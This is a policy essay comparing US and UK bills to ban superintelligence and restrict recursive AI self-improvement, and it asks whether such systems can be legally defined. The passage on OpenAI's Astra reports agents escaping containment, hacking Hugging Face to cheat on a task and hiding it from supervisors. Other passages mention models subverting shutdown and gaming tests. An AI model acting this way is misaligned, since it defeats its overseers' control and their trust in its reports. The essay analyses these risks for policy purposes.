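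- Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The draft names automated AI research and development, and pursuing it intentionally would be a crime.

The Home Secretary could add to each list by regulation.

For the forbidden skills, the Home Secretary would write precautions for developers. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding a model for behaviour that builds a forbidden skill, and watch for other abilities that might carry over to it. The precautions are meant to prevent any "material" improvement, meaning one that an expert would consider a meaningful increase in the system's ability. At least every six months, the Home Secretary would have to review the reasoning behind the precautions, including the evidence that they don't restrict more than necessary.

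The main offence covers some of the same ground as a ban, although this approach sounds milder. Anyone who deliberately produces a material improvement in one of the four skills counts as facilitating superintelligence. Good intentions are no defence, so a British security company could commit the offence by training a model to break into software on its own, even if the company only wanted to find and fix security flaws.

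The rules for accidents are more lenient. If a company trained a general model and discovered that the model had become much better at hacking, a court would presume that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company ignored the risk, or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would have stopped. But skipping a relevant precaution would be enough to establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. Developers would at least have a list of steps to follow, which gives them some protection against the uncertainty that Reason sees in the American bill.

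ControlAI's bill also defines automated research much more fully than the Sanders–Casar bill does. The definition covers AI systems that carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy", which means that they shape the aims, designs or methods of the research without a person specifying or approving these before each material stage. A laboratory could still use AI heavily if its staff approved every such stage in advance. The definition also includes the design of specialised AI chips. Miotti had said that *A Narrow Path*, the plan the bill grew out of, would not restrict Nvidia's use of AI in chip design, so the bill is stricter on this point.

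The penalties are heavier than in the American bill. An individual could receive a life sentence for the main offences or for pursuing automated AI research. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus a daily fine if it carried on. After a conviction for one of the main offences, the court would have to order the forfeiture and destruction of the relevant model weights, data, code and hardware, except anything needed as evidence.

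Employees who contributed to an offence would count as having committed it themselves. They would have a defence if they could prove that they didn't intend to take part, couldn't reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The Home Secretary would also have to set up protections for whistleblowers and for developers who report their own accidents.

To monitor computing power, the Home Secretary could designate major suppliers, who would have to record who uses it, how much each customer gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report customers it suspected of breaking the law.

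Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and run their own tests on AI systems. They could also forbid the company from watching or recording the tests, which would make it harder to train the next model to pass them. If the Home Secretary reasonably believed that one of the four skills was approaching a dangerous level, he or she could issue an emergency direction halting the work for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule. The minister would have to consider less restrictive measures and give Parliament reasons for any renewal, but would not need Parliament's approval for the direction.

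All this applies only to activities in the United Kingdom. A training run in an American data center might still count if a substantial part of the technical or organizational work took place in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. The government would also have to seek a worldwide treaty and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject at least twice a year. The ban has no expiry date.

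The bill has drafting flaws. For example, the clause that sets the fine for ignoring the precautions cites the wrong subsection, and Parliament would have to correct it. The bill is unlikely to get that far, because the government has refused to back it and bills from individual MPs seldom become law without its support.

### Khanna's conditional ban

Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively self-improve, according to a CNBC report on a summary of the bill (relayed in Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). It would also ban models that, on their own, change their core objectives, their containment or the controls for shutting them down. A model that did none of these things could remain legal even if it were far more capable than any person.

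The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Developers would still need approval after the safeguards were written, so the bill would in effect start as a moratorium and become a licensing system. How strict it is in the long run would depend mostly on the agency, which would write the safety rules and set the standards for testing and human control. The agency might approve many self-improving models or none, depending on how cautious it is and how close it is to the industry.

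This is closer to what Marcus wanted from the Sanders–Casar bill, because companies would have a standard to aim for. That would worry people who think nobody should ever build such systems.

The agency would also license the training and deployment of frontier models and regulate the advanced chips that laboratories use. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. This could be an advantage over rules that apply at release, because the auditors might also see models that a company uses only internally.

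The criminal penalties cover more specific acts than the other bills do. Employees could face charges for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and anyone could face charges for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. Engineers can tell much more easily whether they have switched off a log than whether their work "could lead to" superintelligence. Deploying an AI model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

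Khanna based the bill on conversations with safety groups, including METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research. He told CNBC that he wanted it to "give voice to the AI safety community". Khanna had not yet introduced the bill when Stan wrote about it on September 29. The final text could settle questions that the summary leaves open, such as whether a model counts as improving itself if people approve each change.

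### A "skinny bill" against self-improvement

Casar has since suggested that Congress could start with a smaller bill. In early November 2026, the day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI" on X. In a podcast interview released on November 11, he proposed a "skinny bill" to restrict recursive self-improvement "until we have better control on the situation". Reason reports that he called it an important priority for the new Congress and thought it might win Republican support.

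A short bill could attract more votes because it would not need to create a cabinet department, which many Republicans would oppose whatever they thought about AI. The word "until" also makes it a moratorium, so legislators who reject a permanent ban could vote for it. But without a department, someone else would have to decide when control had improved enough to lift the moratorium.

The effect of a bill about recursive self-improvement alone would also depend on how it defined the term. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason notes that the act uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. Casar could borrow the act's clause on automating or greatly accelerating AI research, but people already dispute whether that clause outlaws current models. ControlAI's test of whether a person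 approved each stage in advance is more precise.

| Bill | Target | Duration | Trigger | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Superintelligence, its precursors and, for a time, all advanced AI | Permanent ban; the pause ends once a new department has staff and rules | Meeting either definition or showing one of six precursor traits; 10^25 training operations for the pause | 20 years in prison; dissolution of a company |
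| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK draft) | Systems that threaten national security, and automated AI research | Permanent | Intentional or reckless development of such a system; intentional pursuit of automated AI research | Life in prison; for a company, the greater of £18 million or 10% of turnover, plus daily fines |
| Human Control Over AI Act (US, planned) | Models that improve themselves or change their own controls | Until safeguards exist and an agency approves | Self-improvement or self-modification without approval | Criminal penalties for disabling safeguards or knowingly deploying an unauthorised system |

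## Can superintelligence be defined precisely enough to be outlawed?

To convict anyone under the main clause of the Sanders–Casar bill, prosecutors would have to prove that a particular system was a superintelligence. Ordinary usage wouldn't help them much. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the word generally refers to theoretical AI that goes beyond artificial general intelligence, which would only equal human reasoning. But the week Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake". A criminal law therefore needs its own definition, and existing definitions would outlaw quite different systems from one another.

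### Comparisons, powers and stand-ins

Many definitions compare AI with people. The 2025 superintelligence statement requires a superintelligence to outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Under S. 2938, the Senate bill on testing advanced AI, it need only "match or exceed" people at most kinds of thinking, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. But the bill also requires that it can work for long stretches without supervision in open-ended settings and has the potential to alter itself to escape human control. A system that only answered questions would fall outside this definition, however capable it was.

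Definitions that compare AI with humans are easy to understand but hard to apply. A model may answer tax law questions better than the average adult but worse than a good tax lawyer, so the result depends on which humans the court chooses for the comparison. It also depends on how the court counts domains. Medicine could be one domain or fifty, and that choice could decide whether a system outperforms humans in "most" domains.

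ControlAI's British definitions identify superintelligence by its dangerous capabilities instead. The draft Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill covers a system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise or get around the state's main authorities. ControlAI also worked with Alex Sobel on a "kill switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. The amendment defines superintelligence as any AI with the ability to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, more than ten MPs from several parties support the amendment. ControlAI thinks this could be the first legal definition of superintelligence if Parliament passes the amendment.

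The amendment is narrower than ControlAI's draft bill in two ways. It covers only systems that can act autonomously, and the word "and" means that they must be capable of all three harms. The draft bill requires independence for the precursor skills but not for superintelligence itself. Read literally, its definition of superintelligence could cover a hacking tool that did serious damage only when a hostile intelligence service was using it.

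A definition based on power targets what supporters of a ban fear, but it is hard to prove that a system meets it. An evaluator can test whether a model breaks into a practice network, but nobody can realistically test whether it could overthrow a government.

Other drafters use measurable stand-ins. SB 3444, a bill before the Illinois General Assembly, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train or had a compute cost above $100 million. A company can check both figures in its own records. Anyone who has "initiated the training" of such a model counts as a developer, so a company can qualify before its model is finished.

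Illinois uses these numbers to decide which companies its transparency rules cover, and a rough proxy is good enough for that. The same numbers would be a poor basis for a long prison sentence, because size alone doesn't make a model dangerous.

A test score can also serve as a stand-in, as in ControlAI's comparison with remote workers. Its draft bill would let the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, prescribe "evaluation methods, thresholds or indicators". But these would measure progress in the precursor skills, not whether a system is a superintelligence.

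### "Match or exceed"

Sanders and Casar's bill covers any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, according to its one-page summary. But in a press release on September 3, 2026, Sanders's office described the target as systems that "surpass human intelligence".

Under "match", the bill would permanently ban AGI as well as superintelligence. A company could not legally build a system as good as people at a broad range of work, which is the stated goal of several leading laboratories. Under "surpass", this clause would allow that system but ban one that was better than people.

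The press accounts of the text introduced on September 23 all point to the higher bar. Cappelletti and Roll Call both use the word "exceeds". Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, describes a system that beats people "in most domains or tasks". "Most" is also more demanding than "a broad range", since a system that matched people in 30 fields out of 100 could satisfy "a broad range" but not "most".

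These are paraphrases, however, and people who summarise bills are careless with these words. For S. 2938, Legisletter has "match or exceed", while Congress Docket describes the same requirement as "superhuman cognitive performance". A journalist could similarly shorten "match or exceed" to "exceeds". The agreement between the accounts makes it likely, but not certain, that Sanders and Casar narrowed the definition.

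None of the accounts mentions systems that someone could "easily" modify, either. Removing that phrase would protect developers from liability for what a stranger might do to their model. It would also open a loophole, because a company could train a base model with superhuman potential and stop just before the inexpensive final refinement needed to bring out that potential.

The wording about power also changed. The summary covered the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Cappelletti and Stan both describe the destruction or disempowerment of humanity but don't mention undermining a government. "Undermining" is arguably broad enough to cover a system that ran thousands of fake accounts to discredit an election.

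The sponsors' statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, also listed systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those to be outlawed. In the one-page summary, a new agency would help remove this ability, which suggests that such systems would be repaired rather than banned.

Some of the early criticism therefore concerns wording that may no longer be in the bill. Marcus published his objections on September 3 and reproduced a widely read post describing a ban on systems that "match or exceed" humans. His complaint that the ban is permanent and unilateral still applies, but a complaint that the main clause bans human-level AI may be out of date.

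### Applying the definitions to Astra

OpenAI's Astra is a useful test case. Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it might qualify as AGI, but this is weak evidence because he had an obvious interest in saying so. Axios reported that during a safety exercise before Astra's release, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment. The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. This is indirect evidence about Astra, but it shows what OpenAI's agents could already do.

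| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement: outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No | Brockman suggested only that it might be AGI, a much lower bar |
| Sanders–Casar summary: matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks | Probably | This is close to the usual meaning of AGI |
| Sanders–Casar bill, as reported: exceeds humans in most domains | Undecided | The result depends on which humans and which domains |
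| Sanders–Casar bill, as reported: can destroy or disempower humanity | Not shown | No safe test could settle it |
| S. 2938: autonomous, at least human-level in most domains, potentially able to modify itself to escape control | Undecided | Long autonomous work is plausible, but the other parts are disputed |
| UK draft bill: can seriously damage national security by defeating state authorities | Undecided | Agents hacked a company, which is weaker evidence about a police force or army |
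| UK kill switch amendment: can do all three listed harms autonomously | Not shown | The agents escaped oversight, but did not upend international stability |
| More than 10^25 training operations | Almost certainly | By Aguirre's estimate, GPT-4 had already used twice that in 2023 |
| More than 10^26 training operations | Probably | OpenAI could settle this from its records |
| Any one Sanders–Casar precursor | Very probably | The sponsors attribute two of the traits to today's models |

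It is clearest which systems a ban would cover under the compute thresholds, which are a poor measure of danger, and under the 2025 statement, which describes systems far more capable than current models. The reported wording of the Sanders–Casar ban falls between these definitions, and it is unclear which systems it would cover. That uncertainty is a problem because violating the clause could lead to 20 years in prison.

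Better evaluations would help only up to a point. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which Reason cites, concerns well-specified tasks, where an evaluator can tell whether the work succeeded. Much human work is harder to evaluate. For example, a good manager and a bad one may both meet every written target. METR also measured a rate of improvement, which can double while a model is still well below human level.

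Some of the uncertainty is about the word "human", and no experiment can show whether it should mean an average adult, a competent professional or the best expert alive. Congress could settle that in a sentence, for example by requiring a comparison with the median worker in each of a fixed list of occupations. The definition would be somewhat arbitrary, but a company could at least test its model against it.

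### Finding out after training

A definition based on ability also has a timing problem. Suppose a company starts a training run in January, expecting a model safely below the legal limit, and tests in April show that the model exceeds it. Deleting the weights would reduce the danger, but the company would already have built the forbidden system.

ControlAI's draft deals with this partly by looking at the developer's intent. Anyone who carries out activities "designed to develop" a superintelligence commits an offence whether or not the project succeeds, so the court doesn't have to wait for a finished system. For accidents, the court would consider how foreseeable the risk was from the information available, and whether the developer ignored warnings or test results. This gives companies a reason to test models during training and stop if the results look bad.

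The court would also consider any extra precautions meant to prevent superintelligence, but not those meant to manage a superintelligent system after it exists. A laboratory that trained its model in a sealed building with no internet connection would get little credit for this, because ControlAI wants to stop such systems from being built at all.

The American bill relies more on advance review. Roll Call reports that the new department's rules would require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. A plan can specify the computing power, data and training method, but someone would still have to predict from these what the model will be able to do. One argument for a ban is that nobody can do this reliably.

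If regulators can predict a model's abilities well enough to judge a training plan, a licensing system looks more practical than supporters of a ban admit. If they can't, developers can't know in advance whether they are about to commit a crime. The supporters' best answer is that uncertainty can itself be a reason not to proceed, which is why the law punishes recklessness. But this works only if the training run in question poses a real and substantial risk, and a court would need evidence of that.

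### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

American courts can strike down a criminal law as too vague if people can't tell what it forbids, which lawyers call a lack of fair notice. Courts can also strike it down if it gives police, prosecutors and judges so little guidance that they can decide for themselves what counts as a crime.

Critics have a good precedent in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for repeat offenders. The law covered earlier crimes that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury", and judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate its risk. To apply the Sanders–Casar bill's phrase "could lead to" superintelligence, a court would similarly have to imagine a system that nobody has built, then decide whether a trait in an existing model might be a step towards it.

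Supporters can also cite precedents. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties under antitrust law even though businesspeople had to judge for themselves when a restraint on trade became unreasonable. Many laws depend on such matters of degree. In *Johnson*, the Court also distinguished the law it struck down from laws that require a jury to decide whether a defendant's actual conduct created a substantial risk. AI laboratories have lawyers and evaluation teams, so they are better placed than most defendants to judge whether their work is legal. A requirement to prove intent or recklessness also protects anyone who honestly and reasonably misjudges what the law allows.

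These points support the main ban more than the precursor clause. A team that announces a plan to build a system smarter than all of humanity has fair notice that the ban applies, whatever the exact definition. The precursor clause may not give fair notice to a team improving a coding assistant, which would have to guess whether better code "could lead to" such a system.

Arbitrary enforcement is the more serious worry. If most frontier companies already have a forbidden system, prosecutors can't charge them all without shutting down much of the industry, so they would have to choose which to charge. An administration could charge a company it disliked and leave a friendlier competitor alone, and the law's wording would support either decision. With only a few companies at the frontier, such a choice would be hard to separate from politics.

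Vagueness matters less when a definition has milder consequences. S. 2938 directs a federal testing programme to look for signs of superintelligence, and the kill switch amendment would give a minister an emergency power. Neither use of the word would by itself make an engineer a criminal. British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires criminal laws to be reasonably foreseeable in their effect.

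### Leaving the tests to a regulator

Supporters can reply that legislators often begin with a broad standard and add precise tests later, as Britain did with drink-driving. Prosecutors at first had to show that alcohol had left a driver incapable of proper control. In 1967 Parliament added a fixed limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. The limit does not perfectly separate safe drivers from unsafe ones, but everyone can know what the rule is.

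Regulators can even help define crimes. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the US Supreme Court allowed the attorney general to temporarily add new drugs to the controlled list, which made producing them a felony. S. 2938 takes a more cautious approach to AI, letting the Secretary of Energy propose a replacement for the 10^26 threshold but requiring Congress to approve it. Under ControlAI's draft, the Secretary of State could add new precursor skills only with Parliament's approval.

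A regulator could turn existing tests for specific AI behaviours into legal limits much sooner than anyone could agree on a test for superintelligence. In a House of Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the minister Lord Leong said there was "considerable debate" about superintelligence, but that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing frontier models against "clear red lines". These included deception and autonomous self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself without help. The institute had run more than 30 such tests in a couple of months.

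The reply therefore answers much of the objection about fair notice only if passing the tests protects a developer. Under ControlAI's draft, the results would be evidence of a material improvement in a forbidden skill, "but not conclusive evidence", so a company could stay below every threshold and still face prosecution. There is a good reason for this. A guaranteed exemption would encourage companies to train models to pass the tests while keeping the dangerous ability. One compromise would be to protect companies that pass the tests honestly from criminal charges, but still let the regulator order them to stop.

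Delegation doesn't solve the scientific problem, though. Parliament could choose its alcohol limit using evidence from many drivers and crashes. A regulator has no superintelligences to study, so it couldn't check how close a score of 80 was to the danger. It would have to set the limit well below its best guess of where the danger begins, and the lower the limit, the greater the number of useful systems it would ban.

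### Why drafters turn to precursors

Precursors avoid some of this difficulty because evaluators can look for them in existing systems. Legislators who ban them also don't have to specify exactly when a system becomes superintelligent. If nobody may build a system that automates AI research or hacks on its own, companies might never get close to superintelligence, and courts might never have to define it.

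Banning precursors to superintelligence makes the ban much broader. Roll Call lists the capacity to deceive humans among the American bill's precursors, and almost any capable chatbot can write a convincing lie when asked. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. But a general model that helps doctors can probably deceive people as well as any other, so a literal reading of the clause would threaten the uses he wants to keep.

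ControlAI's draft covers deception more narrowly. Its manipulation skill includes only the ability to get people to do things that would foreseeably cause serious harm or damage public safety, health or national security, and it exempts protected expression. But the skill of acquiring money has no minimum sum, so an agent that ran a small online shop and earned enough to rent its own server might have it. The skill of developing dangerous technology applies to vehicles and robots "capable of causing physical harm", which could cover a system that designs delivery vans without human direction.

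Developers would also have to manage harmless abilities that could contribute to forbidden ones through "shared techniques" or "underlying competencies". Ordinary programming is the obvious example in the case of hacking. The draft requires the burden on each developer to be proportionate to the risk, so a regulator might leave a simple coding tool alone. But a frontier laboratory's best-selling product may be a coding agent, and the rule could restrict much of its business long before anyone had to decide whether the agent was superintelligent.

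## Can self-improving AI be separated from ordinary AI research?

The Sanders–Casar bill, ControlAI's British draft and Khanna's planned bill would all restrict AI that does AI research. But developers have long used software to improve AI, and even ControlAI doesn't want to outlaw every such use. Anthropic's June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". AI research can be automated to many lesser degrees, and the proposals draw the line at different points.

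### From tuning settings to building a successor

The simplest kind of automation is tuning. Before a training run, engineers must choose settings such as how strongly the network adjusts its weights after each mistake. They often use a short program that tries many combinations and keeps the best one.

A model can also write code for people. An engineer asks for a function, reads the result and decides whether to use it. Anthropic's staff worked this way with early chatbots from 2023 to 2025, copying snippets into their text editors.

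With more automation, one model helps train another. It may write worked solutions for the second model to imitate, as DeepSeek's R1 did, or grade the second model's answers so that training rewards the good ones.

Agents can go further and do whole pieces of research. A person sets a goal, and the agent plans experiments, runs them and reports back. Full recursive self-improvement is the most automated case, in which people would at most watch.

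The table gives the most natural reading of each proposal.

| Work | *A Narrow Path* | First precursor in the Sanders–Casar bill | Summary of Khanna's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A handwritten program tunes training settings | Legal | Probably legal | Legal |
| A model writes code that people review | Legal for trivial functions, illegal if the model plays a "major role" | Probably illegal if the model is a strong programmer | Legal |
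| A model writes or grades training material for another model | Probably illegal | Probably illegal | Unclear |
| Agents run experiments towards a goal that people set | Illegal | Illegal | Unclear |
| A system designs and trains its successor | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal without an agency's approval |

ControlAI's rule depends on how much the AI contributes, and it would probably cover some ordinary work. For years, developers have trained "reward models" to predict which answers people will prefer, then used those predictions to train chatbots. A reward model is itself what ControlAI calls a "found system", so a strict regulator could forbid this standard method of making chatbots helpful and polite.

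The American precursor, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, depends on what a system can do, regardless of how people use it. This makes it hard to allow one kind of automation and forbid another, because the same general model may be able to fix a typo, write training data and run an experiment.

The word "self" creates a different problem in Khanna's wording. His bill would ban models that recursively self-improve, as Stan reports, but today's agents mostly help build other models. If a company uses one model to train a separate, better one, a lawyer could argue that neither has improved itself. The ban would need Anthropic's definition, or something like it, to cover successor models.

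### How much AI research does AI already do?

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR found that scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

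METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess is right, Anthropic without AI's contribution would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as it was before, and a ban that stopped its models from doing AI research would remove most of the acceleration.

These numbers are uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Most of the test tasks have clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so outsiders must rely heavily on METR's judgment.

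METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. But researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

OpenAI has found something similar. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied a lot with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models.

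In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI compared the amount of work done by agents and people. Until June 2026, the agents in its research division ran for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labor. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities.

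Anthropic's June paper has the most detail about individual kinds of work. By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily better code. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher can do.

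Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) misreports this as Claude being able to run its own operating code 52 times faster. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold result as a speed-up in real training.

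Models are weaker at deciding what to try. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, acting as judge and able to see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But in 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The second result is a better guide to whether Claude could replace a good researcher, which it could not do at that point.

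Some researchers think the companies exaggerate. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who complained in a post that the companies were joining a "hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa expected AI to keep progressing, perhaps faster, but saw no game changer. Both were responding to Anthropic's June paper, which relied heavily on the amount of code. METR's later estimate is harder to dismiss because it measures how fast the models improved, but it doesn't show that the models will soon improve without people.

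In late 2026, the leading companies had agents running experiments towards goals that people set, and the agents often needed help. When ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024, its rule against AIs improving AIs would have disrupted little of Anthropic's coding, but today it would outlaw the way the company does most of its programming. This change makes the rule much harder to pass, although supporters could fairly reply that it also shows how quickly the danger they described has grown.

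### Is "no AIs improving AIs" too broad?

*Critique of The Narrow Path* makes two objections to ControlAI's rule. The first is that nobody can draw a sensible line between a "major" and a minor contribution. A programmer might ask an AI tool to draft a routine function for tuning a model's settings and then edit the draft. The programmer could have written the function without help, but the tool made the work much faster. The rule doesn't specify how much faster the work can get before the tool's role is major. Laboratories would have enormous incentives to push for a loose reading, because the rule interferes with their basic work. The line would therefore be either too strict to enforce or too weak to matter.

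Giftson T (2025), in *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, had similar trouble during a policy exercise on ControlAI's proposals, first correcting vague definitions and then finding that the policies on AI capabilities were not technically sound.

The other objection is that the rule adds little safety. ControlAI intends the rule to prevent an unforeseen "intelligence explosion" and to stop people from using AI to break through other limits. According to the critique, the explosion is too controversial a basis for such a burdensome rule, and other measures would work better against people who break the limits. ControlAI's plan already forbids systems that can escape, systems that nobody can bound and systems with superhuman general intelligence. If regulators could enforce those rules, it would matter much less whether a person or a machine had written the training code.

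The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) that an AI system able to improve itself would have reason to fear the result, just as people have reason to fear a more capable AI system, because the improved version might not share its goals. If Salib is right, regulators should worry less about AI systems that improve themselves on their own initiative and more about other risks. But this does little to weaken the case for restricting companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are assigning self-improvement research to their agents, so it can go ahead whether or not an agent would have chosen to do it.

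Defenders of ControlAI's rule have a good reply to the second objection. The other three rules work only if someone can test each model before the next one arrives. According to a passage of the plan quoted in the critique, this rule is meant to keep the feedback loop "slow and supervisable, understandable and manageable by humans".

A made-up example shows why speed matters. Suppose the first model takes six months to develop, and each model halves the time needed to develop the next. The second takes three months, the third takes six weeks, and the tenth takes less than nine hours. All ten take just under a year. A regulator who needed three months to test each model would fall behind at the third. If the law required a three-month wait between generations, the same ten would take more than three years.

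Nobody has seen development times shrink like this, and they could not keep halving forever. Anthropic expects that if AI systems ever build their successors without people, the pace will depend on the computing power and efficiency gains available to them. Goldstein predicts that innovation will take seconds instead of months, but gives no evidence that training, which still needs chips and electricity, could happen that fast. Even a smaller speedup would matter, because if development went twice as fast, a regulator would have half as long to test each improvement.

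Human involvement can also limit speed. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computing, the slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. If people keep doing a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast, even if machines finish the rest instantly. Anthropic has already run into this limit because its engineers cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. A company would want to remove this bottleneck, but a supporter of the ban would see it as a safety feature.

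The defenders also worry that people will lose track of what the machines are doing. Today's models sometimes behave in ways their developers didn't intend. Anthropic warns that these failures could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. In July 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The text, which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark reproduced, describes a real risk that AI development will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

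The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down automated AI research, but they did not ask for a ban. Their statement supports ControlAI's account of the danger better than its proposed rule. Speed and lost oversight are good reasons to restrict systems that do most of the research themselves, but weak reasons to restrict a programmer who has an AI tool write a function and then reads it.

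### What would happen to automated safety research?

A broad ban could also stop AI systems from helping to make AI safer. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, for example, researchers gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

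The researchers measured progress in closing the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when it trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, working for a combined 800 hours and using about $18,000 of computing. That is less than the $23,000 a day that OpenAI's heaviest users were spending on agents by November, according to Udinmwen.

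The agents designed every experiment themselves, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The problem also had a clear score, unlike many questions in AI safety, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests will still do so when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

*A Narrow Path*'s rule against AIs improving AIs would probably outlaw this experiment, since the agents played the main role in research on training better models. The American precursor clause would forbid the agents themselves, because a model that can do safety research can also do other AI research. If the work needed approval at all, Khanna's agency could grant it.

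The essay *AI for AI safety* argues that it is crucial to use AI labor to help make new systems safe, forecast their risks and restrain dangerous development. OpenAI notes that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research. If AI progress continues at its present speed, human safety researchers may be unable to keep up without this help.

Supporters of a ban could answer that this urgency comes largely from the automation they want to stop. If AI systems stopped speeding up the development of new models, human safety researchers would have more time. This argument is persuasive if the ban works everywhere. If it binds only some developers, those who obey would lose a research tool while the others continued to advance. It also depends on people eventually solving the problem without AI's help, and nobody knows whether they will.

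An exemption for safety research would be easy to abuse. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, a method that lets a weak supervisor train a strong model well is useful for safety, but also for a company that wants to build a stronger model and has run out of people able to grade its answers. A regulator could not reliably sort such projects by their purpose. It might do better to approve specific projects with fixed computing budgets, since $18,000 of computing is too little to train a frontier model, though the methods the agents found could still help with one later.

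### Narrower lines

Several people have looked for a line that would stop runaway self-improvement and leave most research alone, but they don't yet agree on where to draw it. The Institute for Security and Technology, which is trying to work out such thresholds in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, notes that experts have no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

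In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts met at the Vatican to discuss AI and nuclear war. They issued a "Rome Declaration" that calls for measures to prevent "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without "the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems" (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended the meeting.

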